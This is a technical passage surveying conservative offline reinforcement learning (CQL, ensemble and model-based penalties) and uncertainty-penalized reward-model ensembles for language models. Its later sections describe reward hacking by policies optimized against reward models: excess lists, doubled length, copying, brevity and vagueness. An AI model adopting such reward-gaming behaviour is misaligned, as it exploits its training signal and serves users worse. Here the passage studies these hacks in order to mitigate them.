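| Common | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.89 | +0.09 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8 | −0.80 |

The policy's value falls by 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.71. This is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which is 7.11. Their KL divergence is only 1.76 because it takes the logarithm of the probability ratio.

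Reductions also accumulate over future steps. If every state had these probabilities and γ were 0.99, the policy's predicted value would fall by about 71. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100.

### Rarity is a poor measure of error

The reduction α(μ/π_β − 1) does not depend on the accuracy of the target. In the example, the log might contain 100 records of the state, 10 of them for the rare action, or a million records, 100,000 of them for the rare action. The estimate is about 100 times as precise with the larger log, but the rare action loses 0.80 in both cases.

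The penalty can also be too small. In the hospital example, doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked stronger, so the records overstate its benefit. If 90 percent of patients received the treatment, conservative Q-learning with α = 0.1 lowers the value of a policy that always prescribes it by only 0.011, no matter how much the records overstate the benefit.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value under CQL maximizes its return in a model built from the data, minus a multiple of its chi-squared divergence from the logging policy. In a one-step problem, that multiple is α. For the log of actions A, B, C and D, with α = 0.1, this policy picks A 86 percent of the time, B 13 percent and C 1 percent. It never picks D, which was not logged, because giving D any probability would make the divergence infinite. With a thousand times as many records and the same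 averages, these probabilities would not change, even though C would then have 4,000 records and would almost certainly be the best of the three logged actions.

Designers can reduce α as the dataset grows. On Atari games, Kumar and colleagues used α = 4 with 1 percent of the available data and α = 1 with 10 percent. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead sets α by type of task, training CalQL, a later variant, with α = 1 for tasks with a robotic hand and α = 5 for all others.

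Kumar and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts α(μ − π_β)/n, where n is the number of records of the action in that state. If α is set so that this penalty lowers the rare action's value by 0.80 with 100 records, the reduction is only 0.00008 with a million. Sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so α must increase as data accumulates for the variant's values to remain lower bounds.

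Buckman and colleagues group CQL with methods that penalize distance from the logging policy. They argue that a principled rule for shrinking this penalty requires an uncertainty estimate, which a designer could use directly, so they doubt that such adjustments are worthwhile. In 2020, they expected uncertainty-based methods to make the whole group obsolete once neural networks could estimate uncertainty well.

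### Which lower bound is proved

If CQL omits the push-up term and α is large enough, then with high probability no action's Q-value at a logged state exceeds its true value. The proof requires μ to choose only actions that the logging policy might take.

Adding the push-up term gives a closer estimate but a weaker guarantee. With μ = π, the policy's estimated average value in each state is a lower bound, but the estimates for individual actions can be too high. In the two-action example with exact targets, the first update makes the common action's value 0.09 too high and the policy's average value 0.71 too low. The push-up term has to use the distribution of logged actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that with any other distribution, the method would overestimate the value of some policy.

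The required α is proportional to the possible sampling error divided by the chi-squared divergence. It falls with more data and rises as the policy gets closer to the logging policy. For example, a policy with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of only 0.11, so it needs an α 64 times as large as the policy in the table.

The policy also changes during training, so the bound holds only if the policy changes slowly compared with the Q-function. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the policy with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the Q-function's.

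*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also bounds how much worse the final policy can be than the logging policy. This bound grows with sampling error and shrinks the more the final policy improves on the logging policy in the model built from the data. A hospital could use such a bound to decide whether to replace its current practice, but it would need to know the constants that describe its sampling error.

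### What a neural network changes

Changing one action's value in a table leaves the others alone, but in a neural network it also changes the values of similar actions. This helps keep the values of unlogged actions finite, but raising a logged action's value can also raise the values of unlogged actions that resemble it. When actions are continuous, the algorithm cannot compute the push-down term exactly, so it estimates it at each state from 10 random actions and 10 actions drawn from the policy. The penalty may miss an overrated action that is unlike any in the sample.

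Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to Q-functions that are linear in known features, provided α is also large enough to offset the error of the linear approximation. They give a similar result for neural networks that behave almost linearly during a small training step, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

In measurements on three Hopper datasets, CQL's predicted values were below the policy's actual returns by 43, 11 and 7, consistent with the bound. Without the push-up term, they were too low by 151, 23 and 157. Taking the lowest prediction of 20 Q-networks, a common way to limit overestimation, still gave values too high by at least 2,470. But CQL's bound can fail if the penalty is too weak. At one setting, some values on datasets of human demonstrations rose above a million.

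The penalty also applies only at states in the dataset. An unusual action may take a policy to a state outside the dataset, where no term in the loss has directly trained the Q-function.

### Restricting the policy or the training targets

Policy-constraint methods restrict the policy, not the Q-values. TD3+BC, for example, trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values and penalizes it for differing from the logged actions. Its successor ReBRAC can also apply an imitation penalty when training the Q-function, but *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) tunes the policy's penalty first because that penalty generally matters far more. The Q-function can still contain large errors. When Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR, another policy-constraint method, on expert Hopper data, the highest Q-value among several random actions exceeded the Q-value of the expert's action. This gap grew during training,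 and the policy eventually got worse.

In-sample methods compute their training targets from logged actions only. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does this with expectile regression, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes. It fits one value per state to the Q-values of the logged actions, weighting underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If half of the logged actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and underestimates count nine times as much, the fitted value is 0.9. The target can thus approach the value of the best logged action without using Q-values for unlogged actions.

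### From leading method to baseline

In their original experiments, Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On data from a single policy, CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods. It far outscored them on some mixtures of random and expert data, with 110.5 on Hopper against 11.1 for the next best method. In medium-sized mazes, it scored 61.2 and 53.7, while no other method scored above 8. With 1 percent of the Atari data, it scored 14,012 on the game Q\*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative. Plain imitation still scored higher than CQL on some datasets, including one for twirling a pen with a robotic hand.

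CQL is now mainly a baseline. In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reported average scores on 15 D4RL datasets for simulated robots:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 66.7 |
| TD3+BC | 67.8 |
| MCQ, which penalizes unlogged actions more mildly | 78.8 |
| Wang and colleagues' own method | 84.5 |

They argue that methods like CQL are often too pessimistic, and their own method adjusts its penalty during training. The comparison comes from the developers of the winning method, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test.

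*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 114 datasets and about 200 settings for most combinations of method and dataset. CQL ranked last of ten methods on continuous control, which includes robot movement and mazes, but third of five on Atari. An imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions ranked first on continuous control. On Atari, imitating only the best-scoring part of the data ranked first, and plain imitation ranked second.

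A faulty implementation probably does not explain CQL's last place. Omi and colleagues also ran the original code on the datasets where a comparison was possible, and it performed similarly. Earlier studies likewise found CQL very sensitive to its settings, details of the code and the kind of data. Rankings also depend on which datasets a benchmark includes. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, the overall winner lost first place in 21 to 25 percent of them.

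Ni and colleagues question whether explicit pessimism is necessary for high scores. Their method, NEUBAY, maximizes average return over a range of plausible models and can adapt after deployment. Across 33 datasets, it performed on par with leading conservative methods, and it set new records on seven. In a simpler test, the data covered only one of two actions. An agent with a large uncertainty penalty always chose the logged action, while an agent without a penalty tried the other action and switched to it if it gave more reward. The agent without a penalty got more reward when the unlogged action was good, but it could discover this only by taking an action with no support in the data.

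## Uncertainty penalties from ensembles of value functions and dynamics models

Conservative Q-learning penalizes rare actions even when the data determines their value well. To penalize uncertainty instead, designers have to estimate it. With neural networks, they usually measure ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several networks trained for the same task. The networks may be Q-functions, or they may be dynamics models, which predict the next state and reward.

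### Why networks disagree away from the data

The members of an ensemble usually share the same design, data and loss, and differ only in their random starting weights. At logged state-action pairs, training pulls all their predictions toward similar targets. Elsewhere, the loss does not constrain the predictions directly, so differences caused by the starting weights can persist.

For example, suppose each member is a simple network that predicts Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the state and action, and x₂ is 0 in every logged record. Training brings w₁ to the same value in every member but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on predictions for the logged data. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the trained members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0 at x = (1, 0), 0.1 at (1, 0.1), and 1 at (0, 1).

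The ensemble's spread grows with distance from the data, as it should if it is used as a penalty. But its size depends on the starting weights, while the actual error depends on the true value of w₂. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true w₂ were −5, all members would nearly agree at (0, 1) even though their predictions were badly wrong.

### Taking the lowest of N values

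Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy against two Q-networks and uses the lower of their two values. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, simply increased the number of networks. Their method, SAC-N, trains every network toward the target

r + γ · min over j of Qⱼ(s′, a′),

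apart from a bonus that SAC gives for varied behavior. The policy also maximizes the lowest of the N values.

If the networks' predictions for an action are normally distributed, their minimum behaves like a lower confidence bound. On average it lies below the mean by about 0.6 standard deviations with two networks, 1.5 with ten, 2.2 with fifty and 3.0 with five hundred. This gap mirrors the overestimate in the optimizer's curse and grows just as slowly with N. Because the number of networks sets the strength of the penalty, strengthening it soon requires many more networks. Subtracting a chosen multiple of the standard deviation from the mean instead lets the designer set the penalty's strength and the number of networks separately.

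To check that the penalty falls on the intended actions, An and colleagues trained ten networks on data from a mediocre policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Throughout training, the gap between the mean and the minimum of their estimates was larger for random actions than for actions from the logging policy.

On 18 D4RL datasets for simulated robots, SAC-N averaged 84.5, compared with 73.7 for conservative Q-learning, 49.9 for imitation and 16.2 for ordinary SAC. SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks on several Hopper datasets, but five or fewer were enough on datasets that recorded a policy's whole training history. The Hopper result is consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that the lowest estimate from 20 Q-networks was still far too high on Hopper.

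### Making the networks disagree in every direction

An and colleagues traced the need for so many networks to how similarly their predictions change with the action. Suppose an action has two components, and two networks agree at a logged action. One network's prediction changes by 1 per unit of the first component and 0.5 per unit of the second, while the other's changes by 1 and −0.5. If the policy increases the first component, both predictions rise equally, so their minimum rises just as fast and there is no penalty. The networks disagree only when the second component changes.

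More generally, the variance of the predictions at a distance k from a logged action, in direction w, is approximately

k² · wᵀVw,

where V is the covariance matrix of the networks' slopes. If V is small in some direction, the policy can move that way almost without penalty. An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that makes the slopes at logged actions less alike. It averaged 85.2 on the same 18 datasets and needed fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks.

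EDAC's added term helped most when there was little data. On 5,000 recorded steps of people twirling a pen with a robotic hand, SAC-N scored 9.5, imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1. On one Hopper dataset, EDAC used 1.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5.1 for SAC with 500 networks, and ran faster than conservative Q-learning.

Both ensemble methods chose actions farther from the logged ones than conservative Q-learning did. They allow an unfamiliar action if the networks' value estimates for it are consistently high. This improves scores but gives less assurance that behavior will stay close to the logged actions, the second of the five requirements for a conservative system.

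### Ensemble penalties in 2026

SAC-N takes the minimum separately for each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this is worst-case optimization over separate intervals. They replace the intervals with an ellipsoid fitted to the members' predictions, so that the set reflects how errors in different actions are related. The worst-case value of a policy π in a given state is then

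π · μ − c · √(πᵀΣπ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the predicted action values, and c sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root is the standard deviation of the policy's average value. For treatments X and Y, whose values always sum to 1, a coin flip between them would have a standard deviation of 0 and incur no penalty.

The ellipsoid's advantage over the minimum was largest with little data. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, the ellipsoid scored 97 with 1,000 records and the minimum scored 69. With 100,000 records, the scores were 104 and 98. In a pole-balancing task with 1,000 records, the ellipsoid scored 79 and the minimum 76, both below the 90 scored by the policy that collected the data. Chenreddy and Delage obtained similar results with a single network, producing the spread by varying an extra random input.

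When all members of an ensemble train toward the same target, the loss alone can make their predictions identical. Designers have to preserve disagreement by other means, such as stopping training early. Low disagreement can therefore result from long training as well as from good data.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses only the two Q-networks that most algorithms already have. It takes half the gap between their predictions as the standard deviation, and shifts the actions used in training toward those with a higher lower confidence bound on their value. This takes little computation but is imprecise. If the two predictions are independent normal draws, half their gap is less than a tenth of the true standard deviation about 11 percent of the time. A policy that searches many actions can find some where the networks agree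 by chance. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) instead scales the penalty in conservative Q-learning with a single network that scores how close an action is to the data.

### How a shared target can turn a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N and EDAC train all their networks toward one pessimistic target. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) found a flaw in this common design and compared it with independent targets, where each network learns from its own prediction for the next state and the system subtracts the spread across networks only when it updates the policy.

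Their analysis uses extremely wide networks and a fixed policy. For each logged step, let the next pair be the next state together with the action the policy would take there. After fitting, member i's predictions at all the next pairs are

Qᵢ = Cy + δᵢ.

Here y is the list of targets at the logged pairs, and C is a weight matrix shared by all members. The term δᵢ is what remains of member i's starting weights. It averages 0 across members, and A denotes its standard deviation at each next pair.

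Let R be the list of logged rewards, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, which adds up effects over future steps. The two designs then differ as follows:

- With independent targets, y = R + γQᵢ. Solving for Qᵢ gives B(CR + δᵢ). The mean is BCR, and the penalty is the standard deviation of Bδᵢ, which cannot be negative.
- With shared targets, y = R + γL, where L is the mean minus the standard deviation. This gives L = C(R + γL) − A, so L = B(CR − A). The penalty is BA, which can be negative.

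BA can be negative because C can contain negative weights. For example, if a straight line is fitted through values at 0 and 1, raising the value at 1 lowers the line at −1. Similarly, lowering a target at one point can raise a prediction at another.

Suppose there are two logged steps, γ is 0.9, and the standard deviations in A are 0.1 at the first next pair and 1 at the second. Suppose also that raising the second target by 1 lowers the prediction at the first next pair by 0.5, and that all other weights in C are 0. With shared targets, pessimism lowers the second target by 0.9, which raises the prediction at the first next pair by 0.45. Subtracting that pair's own standard deviation of 0.1 leaves its value 0.35 higher than without pessimism. With independent targets, the penalty at that pair is the standard deviation of δ₁ − 0.45δ₂, which is about 0.46 if δ₁ and δ₂ are independent.

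If B has no negative entries, shared targets are overcautious instead. Their penalty is at least as large as the penalty from independent targets, because it adds the standard deviations as though all the errors occurred together. Pessimistic value iteration is overcautious for the same reason.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how easily the bonus arises. They generated random datasets of five episodes with five steps each, in which states and actions each had 30 random components. They used linear models, for which the same algebra holds, and set γ to 0.5. In 221 of 1,000 runs, the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one next pair. This count excludes runs in which training could diverge, so the share among valid runs was at least 22 percent.

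The simulation shows that the problem can arise without a carefully constructed example. It does not measure how often the problem occurs in practice, since a run counted even if only one of 25 pairs was affected. Shared targets also gave sensible lower bounds in a small test with ordinary networks, where an agent moved along a line with a gap in the data. The algebra covers the mean minus the standard deviation, so it does not directly apply to the minimum used in SAC-N.

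### Results with independent targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method called MSG on independent targets. Its policy maximizes the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. In the benchmark's hardest mazes, a simulated four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches the goal, so the method has to combine parts of different recorded paths:

| Large-maze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
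|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The CQL and IQL scores come from earlier papers, and the MSG scores are for its best settings. The comparison with shared targets is more informative, because the programs differed by only two lines of code. With shared targets, using the ensemble's minimum failed completely in the medium and large mazes, as did using its mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, whether the ensemble had 4 or 64 networks.

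On the simpler robot tasks, the shared minimum with four networks matched MSG, but with 64 networks it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. The larger ensemble applies a stronger penalty of about 2.3 standard deviations instead of 1.0, so the flaw in shared targets may not be the only cause. A shared minimum can work well on such tasks when the number of networks suits the dataset, as An and colleagues' high scores show.

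With 64 independent networks, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ensembles that share most of their weights trained faster, but they failed in the mazes under most settings.

MSG sometimes also needed the penalty from conservative Q-learning, especially when the data came only from experts. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble cannot predict the value of poor actions if its training data contains none. Ensemble disagreement may therefore be inadequate when the data contains only acceptable behavior, a common situation for designers who want conservatism.

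### Penalties inside a learned simulator

Model-based methods train dynamics models on the log and use them as a simulator. The policy trains in this simulator, so it can try actions that the log does not contain. Each simulated run, or rollout, starts from a logged state and usually lasts only a few steps, because prediction errors accumulate.

The policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulator, and two methods from 2020 use an ensemble of dynamics models to prevent this. Given a state and action, member i predicts a normal distribution of next states with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward:

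r − λ · max over i of ‖Σᵢ‖,

where ‖Σᵢ‖ measures the size of the covariance matrix. The penalty uses the largest noise that any member predicts, so it can also be high where the environment is random but well understood.

MOReL measures disagreement by the largest distance between two members' mean predictions:

max over i and j of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖.

If the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large negative reward; otherwise there is no penalty. With a threshold of 1, for example, a disagreement of 0.9 adds no penalty, while 1.1 ends the episode.

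### A perfect simulator makes the methods fail

If simulator errors are the problem, a perfect simulator should give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. The uncertainty is then zero, so the penalties disappear and MOPO, MOReL and similar methods all reduce to the same procedure. The table gives average scores over three datasets per robot for MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, and for RAVL, the method that Sims and colleagues proposed as a remedy:

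| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

MOBILE's scores collapsed for two of the three robots. HalfCheetah was an exception, with almost no change on two of its three datasets.

The short rollouts cause this. Suppose an agent starts anywhere between 0 and 2 on a line, moves at most 1 per step, and trains on rollouts of three steps. It can reach 4 in two steps and 5 in three, so it can reach the states between 4 and 5 only on the last step and never acts from them. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

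Edge-of-reach states appear in the simulated data only as next states, so their values enter the Bellman targets but training never corrects them. If one of these values is too high, the policy heads for that state, and the updates pass the error back to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, 96 percent of the error remains after it has passed back four steps. Unlogged actions cause the same problem in ordinary offline Q-learning.

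Sims and colleagues confirmed the explanation in a simple environment where an agent moves on a plane. When they used the true dynamics but cut rollouts from the full 30 steps to 10, the predicted values grew without limit, and the policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. They then corrected the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 percent of states during training, and the agent learned the task.

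Simulator errors could not explain the failures on the robot benchmark either. On one Walker2d dataset, predicted values exceeded 10 billion when the policy trained in a learned model without a penalty. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones.

### Why the penalties had worked

Dynamics models tend to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Penalties meant for errors in the dynamics model therefore also discouraged the policy from heading for states with untrained values. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among Q-networks was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. These correlations support the explanation, but the overlap is only partial, and the collapse under the true dynamics is stronger evidence.

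A penalty can thus work for a reason other than the stated one, and then fail when conditions improve. A better simulator removed the protection that MOPO and similar methods had provided by accident. Shared targets raise a similar concern, because they can score well even though the algebra does not guarantee the lower bound meant to justify them. Enlarging the ensemble lowered the shared minimum's scores on several datasets, although a larger ensemble should estimate uncertainty better. High benchmark scores alone therefore do not show that a penalty works as its designers intended. One can test this by improving the part that the penalty is supposed to compensate for and checking whether performance also improves.

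### Penalizing the values instead

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) drops the penalty on the simulator. It trains several Q-networks on the simulated data, uses their minimum in the target as SAC-N does, and adds EDAC's term for making the networks differ. The networks disagree about edge-of-reach states because training never fits their values there, so the minimum is low. Ten networks were enough for most datasets. The networks again share a target, so the design does not rule out the problem that Ghasemipour and colleagues identified, although the benchmark scores show no sign of it.

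Taking the same minimum over Q-networks has a different effect in RAVL than in EDAC. EDAC trains its networks on logged actions, so they tend to disagree when the policy departs from the log. RAVL trains its networks on actions that the current policy takes in the simulator, so they can agree about behavior that never appears in the log, as long as that behavior has occurred in the simulator during training. Sims and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it is one when the simulator is accurate. But RAVL offers little protection when the simulator's prediction for an unlogged action is confident but wrong, because all the Q-networks then learn from the same incorrect data.

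The standard robot benchmarks rarely expose this weakness because the dynamics models learned on them are very accurate over short rollouts. In harder tests with only camera images as input, Sims and colleagues got better results by also keeping a penalty on the dynamics model.

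## Uncertainty penalties on reward models for language models

Designers can also apply ensemble penalties to the reward models that score a language model's responses. The reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model, which limits how much their scores can differ.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several reward models on the same human comparisons, with different random seeds.
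2. Put their scores on a common scale.
3. Combine each response's scores into one number, which should be lower when the models disagree.
4. Optimize the policy against that number, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so each reward model can have a different constant offset for each prompt.

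Suppose model A scores two responses 0 and 1, and model B scores them 12 and 10. Taking the minimum for each response gives 0 and 1. This selects the second response, and model B has no influence on the choice. Shifting each model's scores to average zero gives −0.5 and 0.5 for A and 1 and −1 for B. The minimums are then −0.5 and −1, which selects the first response. Constant offsets in the models' scores also distort the variance between models, but they do not affect how the mean ranks responses to a prompt.

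Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constants by adding a small term to the training loss:

0.01 · (score of preferred response + score of rejected response)².

This pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, uses a similar term and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. The term is unnecessary for reward models trained on ratings of single responses, because the ratings fix the scale.

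### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Eisenstein et al. (2023) also tried the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The rules can rank responses very differently, as in this example with five models and λ = 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
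|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single very high score, so an optimizer that uses the mean could exploit one faulty model. The minimum and the variance penalty both select A. The variance penalty gives B a value lower than any of its five scores, because it squares the high score's distance from the mean. The penalty also depends on the units, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

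### Coste and colleagues: ensembles against a gold model

Coste et al. (2023) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The gold model, a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences, labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data, differing only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

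For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward above that of the average single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy labels. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum reward or a variance penalty did not.

Most of this gain came from using an ensemble rather than from the rule for combining its scores. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final responses beat those from single models 57.8 percent of the time with the mean, 58.3 percent with the minimum and 58.2 percent with the variance penalty. The rule mattered more for reinforcement learning with PPO. With proxy reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 56.2 percent for the mean and 63.1 percent for the variance penalty, each with a standard deviation of about 3 points.

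In reinforcement learning, the ensemble minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which markedly reduced performance.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores rose about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20 percent under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy moved toward responses on which the reward models disagreed.

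Picking the single model with the best validation results would not have been a reliable substitute. Best-of-n sampling did not overoptimize the proxy with the highest validation loss, but it did overoptimize some proxies with lower losses.

### Eisenstein and colleagues: a grid of 25 reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether the members of such ensembles differ enough. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

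The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the source articles. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences.

On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on responses selected by optimization. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it assigned rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. The overestimate measured by varying only the fine-tuning seed was therefore less than half of that measured by varying the pretraining seed.

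Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five, varying either the pretraining seed or only the fine-tuning seed. The table shows how often best-of-n responses beat the base policy's responses, as judged by a larger T5 reward model:

| Reward model (3 billion parameters) | Reddit summaries, n = 64 | Assistant replies, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
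| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining diversity helped in both tasks. The pessimistic rules did slightly worse than the plain mean, except with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, where they did slightly better.

Reinforcement learning caused overoptimization even with the more diverse ensembles. When the researchers reduced the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, the larger model's reward fell from −0.46 to −1.78 for policies trained on single reward models. It fell from −0.34 to −0.82 for policies trained on the mean of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. When one standard deviation was subtracted from that mean to penalize disagreement, the reward still fell, from −0.25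 to −0.96.

### The hacks that survived

The researchers then looked for changes in the text itself. They trained policies against an ensemble of five pretraining seeds, using the mean, and against each of its members. They found five reward hacks:

- Lists: about half of the assistant's replies took the form of a list, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data.
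- Length: Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- Copying: the longest passage that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- Brevity: news summaries became much shorter.
- Vagueness: news summaries contained fewer numbers, which reduced the risk of factual errors.

Annotators had slightly favored longer summaries and more copying, and optimization greatly amplified both tendencies. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the hacks to errors that all the reward models share, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't catch them. The evidence is less uniform for lists, because only three of the five single-model policies reached a list rate near 50 percent. A stricter rule than the mean for combining the reward models' scores might have helped there.

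### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Both studies found that ensembles outperform single reward models. But Coste et al. concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization, at least when combined with a small KL penalty, while Eisenstein et al. concluded that ensembles only mitigate it.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both produced the labels and judged the results, so its biases counted as quality. They also added random label errors, which reward models with different seeds can fit differently. A human preference for longer responses is systematic, so every reward model can learn it.

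Eisenstein and colleagues also used a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model as a judge, which had not been trained on the preference data. This judge detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies. A judge that shares the proxies' training data can therefore overstate the benefit of an ensemble.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained for longer, running 20,000 steps at each KL coefficient, while most runs by Coste and colleagues lasted 3,000. This is probably a smaller factor, since the ensembles' gold reward stayed stable when Coste and colleagues extended one experiment to 10,000 steps.

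A policy's text can also have obvious faults even when its gold score is stable. Coste and colleagues describe the sample answers from their penalized policies as strong, but one answer puts Seattle–Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of Seattle. The policy had only 1.4 billion parameters and may have lacked this knowledge.

### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat a response's reward r as random, with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The response's effective reward is

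min over Q of [E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)],

where E_Q is the average under Q. The solution takes three steps:

1. At the minimum, r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) must be the same for every r, because otherwise the adversary could gain by moving probability. Hence Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives KL(Q ‖ p) = −E_Q[r]/β − log C.
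3. Substituting this into the objective cancels E_Q[r] and leaves −β log C.

The effective reward is therefore

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the original distribution p. This is the softened form of worst-case optimization, applied to a single response's reward.

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, changes become free, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. In between, with μ and σ² for the mean and variance of r, the formula expands to

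μ − σ²/(2β) + further terms.

The remaining terms depend on the asymmetry and tails of the distribution of r. If r is normally distributed, these terms are zero, leaving exactly the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

### Ten models, two of which flag a response

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two flag it. Suppose the eight scores are 1 and the two are −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64:

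| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 93% | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −0.84 | −2.60 |

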